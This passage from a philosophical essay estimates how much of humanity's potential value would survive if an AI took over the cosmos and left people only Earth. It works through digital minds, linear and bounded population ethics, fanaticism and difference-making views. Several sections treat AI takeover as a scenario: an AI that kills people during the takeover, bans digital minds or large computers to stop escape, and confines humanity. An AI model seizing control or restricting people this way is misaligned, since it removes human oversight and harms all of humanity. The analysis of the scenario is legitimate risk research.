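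Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical pattern of cause and effect inside a system, and a conventional chip has almost none of the required pattern, whatever program it runs. On this theory, hardware wired like a brain might be conscious, but a simulation of the same brain on ordinary chips would not be. Other theories seem too broad. Shulman and Bostrom note that many, once made precise enough to apply to computers, appear to count extremely simple systems as conscious.

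Nobody knows which of these views is right, and someone who is sure that computers can't be conscious should use the biological count. But this uncertainty affects the surviving share less than it affects Earth's count, because if computers can be conscious on Earth, they can also be conscious in distant galaxies.

### Why the multiplier cancels

Suppose the best technology yields *m* units of value per watt. A reservation with *W* watts can produce *m* × *W*, and a cosmos with *C* watts can produce *m* × *C*. On a linear view, the surviving share is (*m* × *W*) / (*m* × *C*) = *W*/*C* = *s*, which doesn't depend on *m*.

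Earth could support 8 × 10¹⁷ minds at once using the middle case's chips and all of the planet's sunlight. The same chips could run 2 × 10⁴⁷ minds on the 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts of starlight in the reachable universe, so Earth could support about 4 × 10⁻³⁰ times as many minds as the reachable universe. At the Landauer limit, with minds that need only 10¹³ operations per second, both populations are about 250,000 times larger and the ratio is the same.

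Digital minds can therefore raise *u* to at most 1, but they cannot raise *s*. If 11 billion biological people lived on Earth, with lives as good as digital ones, they would achieve about 10⁻⁸ of the value the planet could hold with the middle case's chips. With *s* at 5 × 10⁻³⁰ and nothing of value elsewhere, *f* would be about 7 × 10⁻³⁸. Filling Earth with digital minds would make *f* 70 million times larger, but still only 5 × 10⁻³⁰. Even the 10⁻³² at the bottom of the usual range assumes that people use Earth perfectly.

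Better designs for happy minds don't change this ceiling. If a discovery could make every digital life a thousand times better, *f* would stay the same for a civilization that adopted it on Earth, because the value of the best feasible future would rise by the same factor. If the civilization didn't adopt it, *f* would fall by a factor of a thousand.

### When it makes a difference

The multiplier does not cancel if one compares digital minds on Earth with biological humans in space. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* gives a lower bound of 10³⁴ years of biological human life in the reachable universe, or 10³² lives. The 8 × 10²³ digital lives in the middle case are about 10⁻⁸ of that total, and the 2 × 10³⁰ in the high case are 2%. Biological people on Earth would be only about 10⁻¹⁵ of it. But Newberry assumes that biological settlers use all the starlight and counts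 about 10⁴⁵ lives, so even the high case is only 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of that larger total.

This comparison matters for the human baseline, *h*, but not for *f*, since the best feasible future would include digital minds if they were the best use of resources. Bostrom's lower bound for a cosmos of digital minds is 10⁵² lives, so a humanity that settled space but stayed biological might achieve only 10⁻²⁰ of what was possible. Confining that humanity to Earth would then lose less value than the size of the cosmos suggests. This argument needs a reason why people would embrace digital minds on Earth but reject them in space. Scarcity could be one, because people with a single planet have more reason to use resources efficiently.

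On a bounded view, the multiplier can determine whether humanity loses everything or almost nothing. The table uses the same hyperbolic tangent as before. The first column gives the number of good lives in one unit of total wellbeing, which determines how soon value levels off. The calculations assume that each life counts equally and, as before, that the AI does nothing good or bad with the rest of the cosmos.

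| Lives per unit | *f* with biological people | *f* in the middle digital case | *f* in the high digital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10²⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 10³⁰ | 10⁻¹³ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.96 |
| 10⁴⁰ | 10⁻²³ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

If value levels off at around 10¹⁷ lives, people in biological bodies on Earth would secure most of it. If it levels off at 10⁴⁰, Earth is far too small to secure much of it, even with digital minds. For levels in between, the surviving share depends almost entirely on whether the people of Earth can run digital minds and how efficiently.

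### Whether the AI would permit them, and whether they would be humanity

An AI that leaves people Earth might not let them fill it with computers. The middle case has ten million times as many minds as there are humans today, and they could think together about how to escape. With perhaps 10⁻³⁰ of the computing power in the AI's territory, they could hardly overpower it, but they might escape through one undetected flaw in its defenses. To prevent this, the AI could ban large computers, forbid minds much more capable than humans, or run the minds on its own hardware, where it could inspect them.

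The AI's reasons for banning digital minds entirely, like its reasons for killing people, would be strongest during the takeover and much weaker once it is secure. An AI with some regard for people might then allow digital minds under supervision. On a bounded view where one unit is 10²⁴ lives, allowing them rather than banning them permanently would add nearly two thirds of all attainable value.

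People themselves might also refuse to build such minds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could quickly outnumber humans, outvote them and exhaust any basic income that both groups shared equally. They suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Both sides could do extremely well if they were dividing the wealth of the cosmos. On Earth alone, 0.01% of the sunlight is 17 terawatts, a little less than humanity's current energy use, and it would fall on an area far too small to feed everyone. Humans confined to Earth would have to keep much more of the planet or become digital themselves.

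If they did create digital minds, it is debatable whether those minds' future would count as humanity's. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life and argues that membership of a biological species is a poor guide to what we have reason to value. He adds that permanently ruling out any such transformation of human nature could itself be an existential catastrophe. By that standard, an AI that banned digital minds would deprive people of much of their potential even on Earth.

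But the AI also originated on Earth, so to count the digital minds as humanity and exclude the AI, we need some further difference, such as whether humans chose these successors and passed on values they would endorse. This doesn't change *f*, which counts the value of the whole future regardless of who enjoys it, but it matters to people who care specifically about humanity continuing. Some of them might accept uploads, who would remember having been human, but not newly designed minds, however happy.

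## Views on which value grows in proportion to resources

The lowest estimates of the surviving share all assume a linear view. The standard example is total utilitarianism, which holds that a world's value is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone in it, so a second galaxy of happy people adds as much value as the first.

### Why distant regions add up

Several other moral views share this feature. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, describe the property behind it, which they call separability. Suppose population *Z* will exist whatever anyone does. On a separable view, *X* together with *Z* is better than *Y* together with *Z* exactly when *X* is better than *Y*, so *Z* can be ignored. The separable views they consider nearly all have the form

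value = sum of *g*(*w*) over all lives,

where *w* is the wellbeing of one life and *g* converts it into moral value. Total utilitarianism sets *g*(*w*) = *w*. Critical-level utilitarianism sets *g*(*w*) = *w* − *c*, so a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing exceeds *c*. Prioritarianism uses a *g* that rises more slowly as *w* grows, because it gives extra weight to the badly off. Even there, only the benefit to each person tapers off. Twice as many people with the same mix of lives are still worth twice as much.

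Getting from lives to resources also requires the cosmos to be roughly uniform at large scales. Galaxies vary a great deal, but the differences average out over several hundred million light years, so blocks of space that size contain much the same materials. The best use of each block then yields about the same value, and twice as many blocks yield about twice the value. Specialization and trade might make a larger civilization more productive per star, but Forethought assumes that these gains run out at large enough scales. This is plausible because a delivery between galaxies would take millions of years.

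The main attraction of separability is that it lets people ignore what they can't affect. A well-known objection to average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by their average wellbeing, is that it makes the value of having a child depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Similarly, it would be odd for the value of a billion good lives on Earth to depend on events ten billion light years away. But anyone who thinks the millionth identical paradise adds less value than the first has to accept some such dependence.

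Average utilitarianism may behave like a linear view in practice, even though it differs from total utilitarianism in principle. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people, each with a wellbeing of 1. One option raises everyone to 2, and another adds *n* new people at 1.5. Total utilitarianism favors adding the new people once *n* passes about seven billion. Average utilitarianism never does, because the average would stay below 1.5, while the first option raises it to 2.

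If *z* other beings with average wellbeing *c* exist either way, a group of *N* people with total wellbeing *T* changes the overall average by (*T* − *cN*)/(*N* + *z*). When *z* is much larger than *N*, the denominator hardly varies between options, so the ranking depends on *T* − *cN*, which is the critical-level formula. With 10¹⁵ background beings at an average of 0.5, adding a trillion people at 1.5 raises the overall average more than raising the original ten billion to 2.

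Tarsney and Thomas think the background population, which includes past animals and any distant aliens, is plausibly orders of magnitude larger than the number of beings who could ever live in the part of the universe we can affect. If so, someone who cares about average wellbeing should also think that confining humans to Earth loses nearly all of humanity's potential value.

### What people on Earth can add

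If the AI's own works are worth nothing (*q* = 0), the formula for linear views reduces to *f* = *s*·*u*. A perfect Earth would be worth about 10⁻³² of the best feasible future, and an ideal society across the whole Milky Way would be worth one 20-billionth. Earth's fraction would be even smaller on views where value grows faster than resources, which Forethought considers very implausible. If value grew with the square of resources, the fraction would be about 10⁻⁶⁴.

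Suppose people confined to Earth start with today's problems and spend a thousand years abolishing war, disease and poverty. This would transform their lives, but it would add at most 10⁻³² on the 0-to-1 scale, because *u* can't rise above 1. Making equally good use of one two-billionth of the light of a single Sun-like star elsewhere would add as much. MacAskill similarly suggests that the gap between today's world and a common-sense utopia may be very small compared with the gap between that utopia and the best feasible futures.

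A perfect Earth might not look like a common-sense utopia. Forethought argues that, on a separable view, some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. That arrangement could be a planet with a long history, or a short experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If ordinary good lives produce far less value per unit of resources, an Earth full of them has a *u* far below 1.

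Some weak evidence suggests that experiences differ this much. In one survey that Forethought cites, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But this could only lower *f* further below 10⁻³².

### A tiny chance of the whole cosmos

The main objection to linear views is that they favor some gambles that would almost certainly kill everyone. Suppose people can either accept a perfect life on Earth or take a gamble that gives them the best feasible future with probability *p* and kills everyone otherwise. If the best feasible future is worth 1, the gamble is worth *p* and Earth is worth 10⁻³². A linear view therefore favors the gamble whenever *p* is above 10⁻³², roughly the chance of a fair coin landing heads 106 times in a row. The break-even point is about 73 heads in a row if the safe option is the whole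 solar system instead of Earth, and 34 if it is the Milky Way.

Forethought considers a less extreme gamble, with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. The alternative is a guaranteed common-sense utopia. If that utopia uses one star out of 10²², then on a linear view, the gamble is about 10¹⁷ times as valuable.

Humans confined to Earth might actually face a choice like this. Suppose a revolt against the AI has one chance in 10²⁰ of winning back the cosmos, and the AI will exterminate humanity if the revolt fails. With a human baseline *h* of 0.1, revolting has an expected value of 10⁻²¹, a hundred billion times the value of staying on Earth. An AI that knew its captives reasoned this way would have some reason not to keep them.

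Philosophers call this pattern fanaticism. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson) defines it as the view that, for any probability above zero and any finite good, there is some larger finite good such that having that probability of getting it is better than getting the smaller good for certain. Most people recoil from this. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) gives an example very close to confinement. The choice is between hundreds of millions of years of prosperity and justice on Earth and a gamble that has a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of something even better and otherwise ends in annihilation.

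A linear view would decline Tarsney's gamble if the prize were only the reachable universe, which is worth 10³² Earths rather than 10¹⁰⁰. Strict fanaticism requires unlimited prizes. Confinement involves a milder version, but it is still worrying because the break-even point is the chance of getting 106 heads in a row.

Linear views can be uncomfortable even when no tiny probabilities are involved. Suppose the choice is between a certain utopia in the solar system and a gamble with a 10% chance of a utopia twenty times as large and a 90% chance of extinction. A linear view values the gamble twice as highly. Many people would still refuse it, and they couldn't justify this with a rule about negligible probabilities, because 10% isn't negligible.

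### The case for accepting the gamble

Wilkinson thinks we should distrust our intuitions here because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, some subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) makes a more direct argument in small steps. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by a thousandth. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one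 chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

The story is less damaging when the available resources are limited. Going from Earth to the reachable universe takes only 32 tenfold steps, and the chance of success after 32 of the devil's trades is still 97%. Someone who accepts them all is committed only to valuing Earth at less than 0.97 of the reachable universe. To value Earth lower, they must be willing to accept worse odds at each step. If they would always take ten times the resources with probability *r*, and extinction otherwise, then *f* is at most *r*³².

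| Chance of success they accept for ten times as much | Most that a perfect Earth can be worth |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10% | 10⁻³² |

Only the last row gives the linear answer. But even in the second row, someone who would accept a 10% risk of extinction for a tenfold gain, at every scale, must conclude that confinement to Earth loses at least 97% of the attainable value.

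Wilkinson's argument from scale supports the last row. He argues that if one prospect is better than another, it should remain better when every outcome in both becomes *k* times as valuable. Someone who prefers a guaranteed utopia in one solar system to a 90% chance of utopia in two should also prefer a guaranteed utopia in one galaxy to a 90% chance of utopia in two. People who accept this principle but reject fanaticism must say that, near some probability, a tiny drop in the chance of success outweighs any increase in the value of success. But Wilkinson measures scale in units of moral value, and the dispute is over whether twice as many galaxies have twice the value. The argument will therefore persuade mainly people who already add up value across lives.

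Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory must be timid, reckless or non-transitive, all of which are troubling. A timid theory sometimes refuses a slightly smaller chance of a prize, however much larger the prize becomes. If a theory isn't timid, a big enough prize can always make up for a slight drop in probability, so a chain of such trades can lead from a certain prize to a tiny chance of a much bigger one. If "better than" is also transitive, so that *A* beats *C* whenever *A* beats *B* and *B* beats *C*, the last gamble in the chain beats the certain prize. The theory is then reckless, which is their word for roughly what Wilkinson calls fanatical.

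Recklessness leads to an obsession with infinity. If any tiny chance of a large enough finite prize is better than Earth, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better than both Earth and the whole finite cosmos. The surviving share would then depend on how much confinement reduced the chance of ever achieving infinite value. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that flourishing future civilizations would be relatively well placed to achieve it, if anyone can. People who can't leave Earth would presumably be less well placed.

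Timid theories can imply that a chance of creating a trillion times as many new lives, with a trillion times the probability, would be no improvement, merely because of what might exist in a galaxy nobody can influence. Beckstead and Thomas find all three options deeply unpalatable and don't choose between them.

### Ignoring small chances

In a 1714 letter, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this rule. In its simple form, the rule gives different results depending on how finely one describes the outcomes. For example, a 50% chance of ten happy years can be divided into countless slightly different decades, each with a probability below any threshold, and applying the rule would mean ignoring them all.

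Beckstead and Thomas fix this by discounting the extreme ends of the range of outcomes instead. But any threshold gives strange results on either side of it. With a threshold of one in 100,000, people on Earth can ignore a one-in-10³¹ chance of gaining the cosmos. A one-in-50,000 chance still counts, and a linear view prefers it to a certain utopia on Earth by a factor of more than 10²⁶, even though the gamble would almost certainly kill everyone.

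Monton adds that we live only once, so a policy that succeeds over endless repetitions is little use to us. Wilkinson replies that countless agents make moral decisions, and if they all maximize expected value, even very unlikely gambles eventually succeed. This reply works for charitable donations, but humanity would stake its existence only once. Even if 10²² civilizations each took a gamble with a one-in-10³¹ chance of success, they would almost certainly all die.

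Uncertainty about how much value exists elsewhere in the universe might favor a tiny chance of the cosmos over a guarantee of Earth, without any appeal to expected value. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a probability of reaching every level of value, and a higher probability of reaching some. Considered alone, neither of these two prospects dominates the other. But suppose we are very unsure how much value exists elsewhere, and add that unknown amount to both. The guarantee of Earth then raises a very wide range of possible totals only slightly, which barely changes the probability of reaching any particular level. The tiny chance of the cosmos can increase that probability by more at every level, in which case it dominates.

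Wilkinson reports Tarsney's argument that our actual uncertainty about inhabited planets is wide enough for a gamble to dominate in many cases, at least down to probabilities of one in a billion. Tarsney would make dominance the general rule for decisions, which leaves people free to refuse a gamble that doesn't dominate.

That freedom may not extend to the case where humans are confined to Earth. For one family of thick-tailed distributions, Wilkinson's condition requires the spread of the uncertainty to be at least the sure gain divided by the probability of winning. For a one-in-10³¹ chance of the cosmos instead of a sure Earth, that is 10³¹ Earths, or a tenth of the value of the reachable universe. If the background population is as large as Tarsney and Thomas suspect, our uncertainty about its total wellbeing could easily be that wide. The result depends on the tails being thick enough,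 and it does not apply to someone who cares only about the difference humanity makes.

Wilkinson also concludes that people who reject fanaticism but accept dominance must prefer the gamble while they are uncertain about distant events, even if they know they would stop preferring it once they learned the truth, whatever it was. He considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

### Refusing the gamble or rejecting the view

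Someone can hold a linear view and still refuse to risk Earth for a minute chance of the cosmos. As Forethought notes, they can combine the view with a ban on fanatical gambles. Losing the gamble would kill eight billion people who could have lived well, and most moral traditions forbid imposing that on them without their consent. The ban leaves *f* at 10⁻³², because the gamble is still the better prospect on the linear view.

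*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) goes further, replying to Beckstead and Thomas that decision theory is a tool that fails when values are huge, and that people can set it aside without being irrational, as they did for most of history. This is a reasonable attitude to the devil's offers. But the 0-to-1 scale is defined using gambles, so it depends on decision theory. Someone who sets the theory aside can still say that the cosmos has room for 10³² times as many happy lives as Earth, but can't convert that ratio into the share of potential value that survives.

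Tarsney takes a position in between. He argues that a general ban on fanatical preferences conflicts with three very plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome could be better or worse. He also notes that real decisions rarely involve tiny probabilities and more often shift a middling one slightly, as when a safety project raises humanity's chance of keeping the cosmos from 50% to 50.0001%. He recommends that people who dislike fanaticism allow themselves incomplete preferences, which leave some gambles and sure things unranked against each other. Then *f* could be a range. A person might prefer Earth to any gamble with odds below one in 10³², prefer the gamble at odds above one half, and have no settled view in between.

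The linear answer is false only if the gamble really is the worse prospect. The gamble could be worse because value levels off as good lives multiply, or because risk itself makes a prospect worse even though value doesn't level off. In the second case, 10³² happy Earths contain 10³² times as much good as one, but a perfect Earth is worth far more than 10⁻³² on a scale defined by gambles.

One way to tell these reactions apart is to remove the victims. In this version, nobody exists yet, and someone must choose between creating a perfect Earth for certain and taking a one-in-10³¹ chance of creating the best feasible future. If the gamble fails, nobody dies. A person who prefers the gamble here was objecting to the killing and can keep the linear view. I suspect most people would still choose Earth, and they must either reject the linear view or explain why their intuition is wrong. The second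 option is defensible, because people judge even a 1% chance badly.

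## Views on which value levels off

Someone may prefer a guaranteed perfect Earth to a tiny chance of the cosmos, even when nobody would die if the gamble failed, because they believe that each additional good life adds less value than the one before. The billionth planet of happy people would then add far less value than the first. Bounded views make this idea precise by putting a ceiling on total value, which also blocks the most extreme gambles that linear views recommend. But Earth alone might still fall far short of that ceiling.

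### Common-sense utopia and confinement

The usual test case is Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia, where a hundred billion happy people can live on Earth or beyond it and join any of a wide range of cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, science keeps advancing without endangering anyone, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of their argument, reports a strong intuition that this utopia is better than a 10% chance of a truly best-case future with extinction otherwise. That puts the utopia above 0.1 on the scale.

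In a 2025 online discussion, MacAskill said that if value has a ceiling, a utopia limited to the solar system is probably more than halfway to it. He argued that people believe in a ceiling because of intuitions like this one, so they should expect it to be very low by cosmic standards. He wasn't endorsing a ceiling, since he also finds such views really problematic.

Confined people would lack some of what makes this utopia attractive. They couldn't leave Earth, the AI would decide what they may build, and their scientists might spend their careers discovering what it already knew. If happiness is all that matters, these losses are small. But Forethought suggests that the value of a future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In one of its examples, five factors score between 0.87 and 0.99 and the sixth scores 0.03. The average is 0.78, but the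 product is 0.02. If self-government is one of the factors and confinement scores 0.03 on it, an otherwise splendid Earth would lose nearly all its value. A larger civilization could make up for using its resources poorly by using more of them, which people confined to Earth can't do.

### How low the ceiling has to be

Suppose that value depends on the total amount of good, *x*, through the curve

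*V* = 1 − exp(−*x*/*B*)

One unit of *x* is everything good that people on Earth produce over the planet's habitable future. *B* sets the scale on which value levels off, with value reaching 63% of its ceiling when *x* equals *B* and 95% when *x* is three times *B*. If people use Earth perfectly, the cosmos could produce about 10³² units, so the best feasible future nearly reaches the ceiling unless *B* is enormous. The surviving share is then *f* = 1 − exp(−1/*B*). The table compares this share with the results from two other curves, again assuming that the AI does nothing good or bad with the rest of the cosmos.

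| *B*, in Earths | *f* with 1 − exp(−*x*/*B*) | *f* with *x*/(*x* + *B*) | *f* with tanh(*x*/*B*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |

The shape of the curve hardly matters once *B* is above 10, because *f* is then about 1/*B*. With the exponential curve, Earth secures at least half of all value only if *B* is below about 1.4 Earths, and at least a tenth only if *B* is below about 9.5. A ceiling of a million Earths is low compared with the cosmos's 10³², but it still makes confinement to Earth a nearly total loss. The Sun alone could power a million Earths with less than a thousandth of its light, since Earth catches less than a billionth.

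MacAskill's remark about the solar system therefore doesn't settle how well Earth alone would do. If his utopia holds a hundred billion people for five billion years, or 5 × 10¹⁸ century-long lives, and scores exactly 0.5, then *B* on the exponential curve is 7.2 × 10¹⁸ lives. An Earth with 11 billion people for a billion years would hold 1.1 × 10¹⁷ lives and score 0.015. With a hundred billion people for the same time, it would score 0.13.

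Few people who share the intuition would expect such a drop. Most would probably rate the utopia just as highly if it had a tenth as many people and lasted a fifth as long. So either the ceiling is lower than this calculation assumes, or the intuition isn't about the number of lives.

The ceiling can't be too low either. As *Beyond Existential Risk* points out, if humanity were already close to it, the upside of a long future would no longer be a reason to prevent extinction. About 10¹¹ people have lived so far. If *B* were between roughly 10¹² and 10¹⁷ lives, most of the attainable value would still lie in the future, and biological people on Earth could secure most of it. That range spans five orders of magnitude, while Bostrom's lower bound for the number of digital lives the cosmos could hold is 10⁵². Apart from the intuition itself, nothing obvious favors a value in that range over 10²⁵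 or 10⁴⁰.

### A universe already full of life

Forethought also argues that most bounded views are linear in practice. The most natural ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which extends far beyond what astronomers can see and may be infinite. Alien civilizations elsewhere have probably created a great deal of value already. Humanity can then change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over such a small range. If this argument is right, Earth's share falls back to about 10⁻³².

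Whether this works depends on the curve. If *Z* units of good exist elsewhere and the cosmic endowment could add *N* units, the surviving share is

*f* = [*V*(*Z* + 1) − *V*(*Z*)] / [*V*(*Z* + *N*) − *V*(*Z*)]

The table sets *B* at 1 and *N* at 10³².

| Good elsewhere, in Earths | *f* with 1 − exp(−*x*/*B*) | *f* with *x*/(*x* + *B*) | *f* with tanh(*x*/*B*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
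| 10 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| 1 million | 0.63 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.86 |
| 10⁴⁰ | 0.63 | 10⁻³² | 0.86 |

The argument works for *x*/(*x* + *B*), where *f* falls steadily toward the linear answer as the background grows, but not for the exponential curve or tanh. With the exponential curve, a background of *Z* multiplies the value of Earth and the value of the whole endowment by the same factor, exp(−*Z*/*B*), which cancels and leaves *f* unchanged. With tanh, a large background raises Earth's share.

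A curve is nearly straight over a stretch only if its slope hardly changes along it. Far from zero, the slope of *x*/(*x* + *B*) changes very slowly, but the slope of the exponential curve falls by 63% over every further *B* units, however far out one starts. The exponential curve is therefore nearly straight over the stretch that humanity contributes only if the endowment is small compared with *B*, however small that contribution is compared with the universe.

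With *B* at 1 and 100 Earths' worth of good elsewhere, confinement to Earth still preserves 63% of humanity's potential value, but that entire potential is only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of the ceiling. Anyone who thinks the human future matters therefore needs a *B* at least comparable to the background. If the background is a thousand Earths, *f* is then about 0.001 or less. If the background is much larger than the whole endowment, all three curves give the linear answer. Forethought's conclusion mostly holds, but it requires the extra premise that distant aliens haven't already made humanity's future practically worthless.

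Life elsewhere might also be bad on balance. Tarsney and Thomas think the average wellbeing of background life is probably slightly below zero if most of it is small wild animals. On the tanh curve with *B* at 1, a background of −100 Earths reduces *f* to about 10⁻⁸⁶. This is because one happy planet barely improves the total, while a cosmos of them could outweigh the suffering and bring the universe's value close to the ceiling.

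### Counting only the difference humanity makes

A ceiling could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. A view of this kind considers only what happens inside humanity's domain, which Forethought compares to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. The background then has no effect, and *f* depends on *B* just as in the first table.

The main objection is that such a view can reject an option that stochastically dominates the alternative. Suppose a distant galaxy contains either one happy planet or none, with equal probability. Plan A creates one happy planet in either case, so the universe ends up with one or two. Plan B creates 2.1 planets' worth of happiness if the galaxy is empty and nothing if it isn't, so the universe ends up with 2.1 or one. Plan B dominates because its worse outcome is as good as plan A's and its better outcome is better than plan A's. But if the exponential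 curve with *B* at 1 is applied to the difference humanity makes, plan A scores 0.63 and plan B scores 0.44.

Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, show that combining a natural version of this outlook with risk aversion leads to such violations. They also find a strong form of collective defeat, in which people who all follow these preferences together leave the world worse than it could have been. They conclude that wanting to make a difference can conflict with true benevolence, the desire for the world to be better.

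The objection applies directly to humanity's confinement to Earth. If we are uncertain enough about distant life, a small chance of humanity getting the cosmos can dominate a guarantee of keeping Earth. A view that still prefers the guarantee, because it counts only humanity's contribution, favors the option that is worse for the universe as a whole.

*Better difference-making views* explores some repairs. One is to compare the outcomes by rank, worst with worst and best with best. Without humanity, the universe in the example has zero planets or one. Plan A improves both outcomes by one, while plan B improves the worse by one and the better by 1.1, so plan B wins, as it should. But under most of the repaired views, the ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available. These views could also favor risky bets even more strongly than ordinary expected value does, and someone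 hoping to protect Earth's score wants the opposite.

A related proposal is to ignore everything one can't causally affect, including the past. Tarsney and Thomas show how this can set people with identical values against each other. Suppose Anna and Ben both want to maximize average wellbeing among the people who live from now on. Anna must create either one person with a wellbeing of 0, who will die before Ben chooses, or one person at −1 who will live later. Ben then creates either three people at 5 or one at 6.

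If Anna creates the earlier person, Ben ignores that life and creates the one person at 6, and Anna's average is 3. If she creates the later person, Ben has to include the −1 in his average, so he creates three people at 5 instead, which gives both of them an average of 3.5. Anna therefore creates the miserable life. Both would have preferred the earlier person and the three at 5.

### Average wellbeing and limited credit for numbers

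On average utilitarianism, a larger civilization matters only if it changes the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. Suppose people would be equally well off on Earth and across the cosmos, and better off than the background population of *z* beings. If *n* people live on Earth under confinement and *N* people live in the best feasible future, then

*f* = [*n*/(*z* + *n*)] × [(*z* + *N*)/*N*]

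With no background, *f* is 1, because a happy Earth has the same average welfare as a happy cosmos. To estimate how many animals have lived, Tarsney and Thomas conservatively assume 10¹¹ mammals at any time over the past 66 million years, or 10¹³ vertebrates over the past 500 million, each living about ten years. The table uses those estimates, sets *N* at 10⁵², and takes Earth's digital population from the earlier middle case for computers.

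| Background beings | *z* | *f* with 10¹⁷ biological people | *f* with 8 × 10²³ digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past humans only | 10¹¹ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past mammals | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Past vertebrates | 5 × 10²⁰ | 0.0002 | 1.00 |
| One large alien civilization | 10³⁵ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
| A thousand civilizations of 10⁵² | 10⁵⁵ | 10⁻³⁵ | 8 × 10⁻²⁹ |

Only the last row gives the fully linear answer. Animals from Earth's past are too few to produce it, compared with the beings the cosmos could hold. But they can greatly reduce the score of biological people on Earth, who would be too few to raise the average much.

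This depends on counting a mouse as one full being. If each animal counts in proportion to its lifespan and its number of cortical neurons, the mammals count as about 2 × 10¹³ humans, and biological people on Earth again score almost 1. Tarsney and Thomas resist such weighting, because a principle that discounts mice will probably discount some humans too.

They also calculate how a background population makes average utilitarians care about the number of people. In their example, people can either raise the wellbeing of today's ten billion from 1 to 1.5, or secure the existence of 10¹⁷ future people with a wellbeing of 2. Earth alone could support about that many. Without a background population, securing the future people is worth about twice as much as the improvement. With 10²⁰ background beings at a wellbeing of 0, it is worth 40 million times as much.

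Even without aliens, average utilitarianism would be linear in resources if a single mind's wellbeing could grow in proportion to its resources. The best future would then give that mind everything. The average would be its wellbeing divided by the number of beings who ever lived, which hardly depends on the mind's resources. A mind with only Earth would therefore achieve about 10⁻³² of the value that a mind with the whole cosmos could.

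Variable-value views, which the philosopher Thomas Hurka introduced in 1983, lie between average and total views. In a simple version, value is average wellbeing multiplied by a function of population size that rises and then flattens. If people are equally well off in both futures and there is no background population, *f* is the same as on a bounded total view. If both populations are far past the point where numbers stop mattering, only average wellbeing matters, and a planet whose people were 10% happier than those in a settled cosmos would have more value.

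Tarsney and Thomas prove that these views also become linear when the background is large enough. They can't give a general threshold, because the function may flatten arbitrarily late. Choosing an exponential function, which helped with bounded totals, doesn't help here. Once the function has flattened, only an average remains, and it behaves as in the table.

Some egalitarian views limit the value of adding people in another way. Asheim and Zuber, for example, rank everyone from worst off to best off and multiply each person's wellbeing by a weight that shrinks by a constant factor with each step up. When everyone is equally well off, total value follows the exponential curve exactly, so Earth scores 0.63 if the weights fall by 63% over as many steps as Earth has people.

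But adding a person moves everyone better off than that person up one rank, and wellbeing counts for less at higher ranks. If enough aliens were slightly happier than the people of Earth, Earth would make the universe worse even if everyone on it had a wonderful life. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and say it "seems crazy to us". Other egalitarian views avoid the problem by subtracting a penalty for inequality from total wellbeing. If the penalty also grows in proportion to population, those views are just as sensitive to scale as total utilitarianism, and Earth scores almost nothing.

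### Variety, achievement and knowledge

Some goods seem to be worth most the first time. Michelangelo's original *David* matters more than a replica, and the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which MacAskill developed with Tarsney, applies this idea to lives and experiences. It represents all possible kinds of experience as a landscape. Each good experience lights up its own spot and a small area around it, and every spot has a maximum brightness, so near-copies in a bright area add little value, while a new kind of experience adds a lot.

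In the simplest case, the landscape has *K* separate regions, and the brightness of each follows the curve *x*/(*x* + 1), where *x* is the amount of good experience in that region. If people on Earth can produce *R* units of good experience and spread them evenly over the regions, they achieve *R*/(*R* + *K*) of the maximum. *K*, the number of kinds of experience, plays the role of *B*. This gives a rationale for the ceiling, which the earlier curves lacked, and a reason to stop accepting gambles on ever larger futures once the extra lives would mostly be near-copies.

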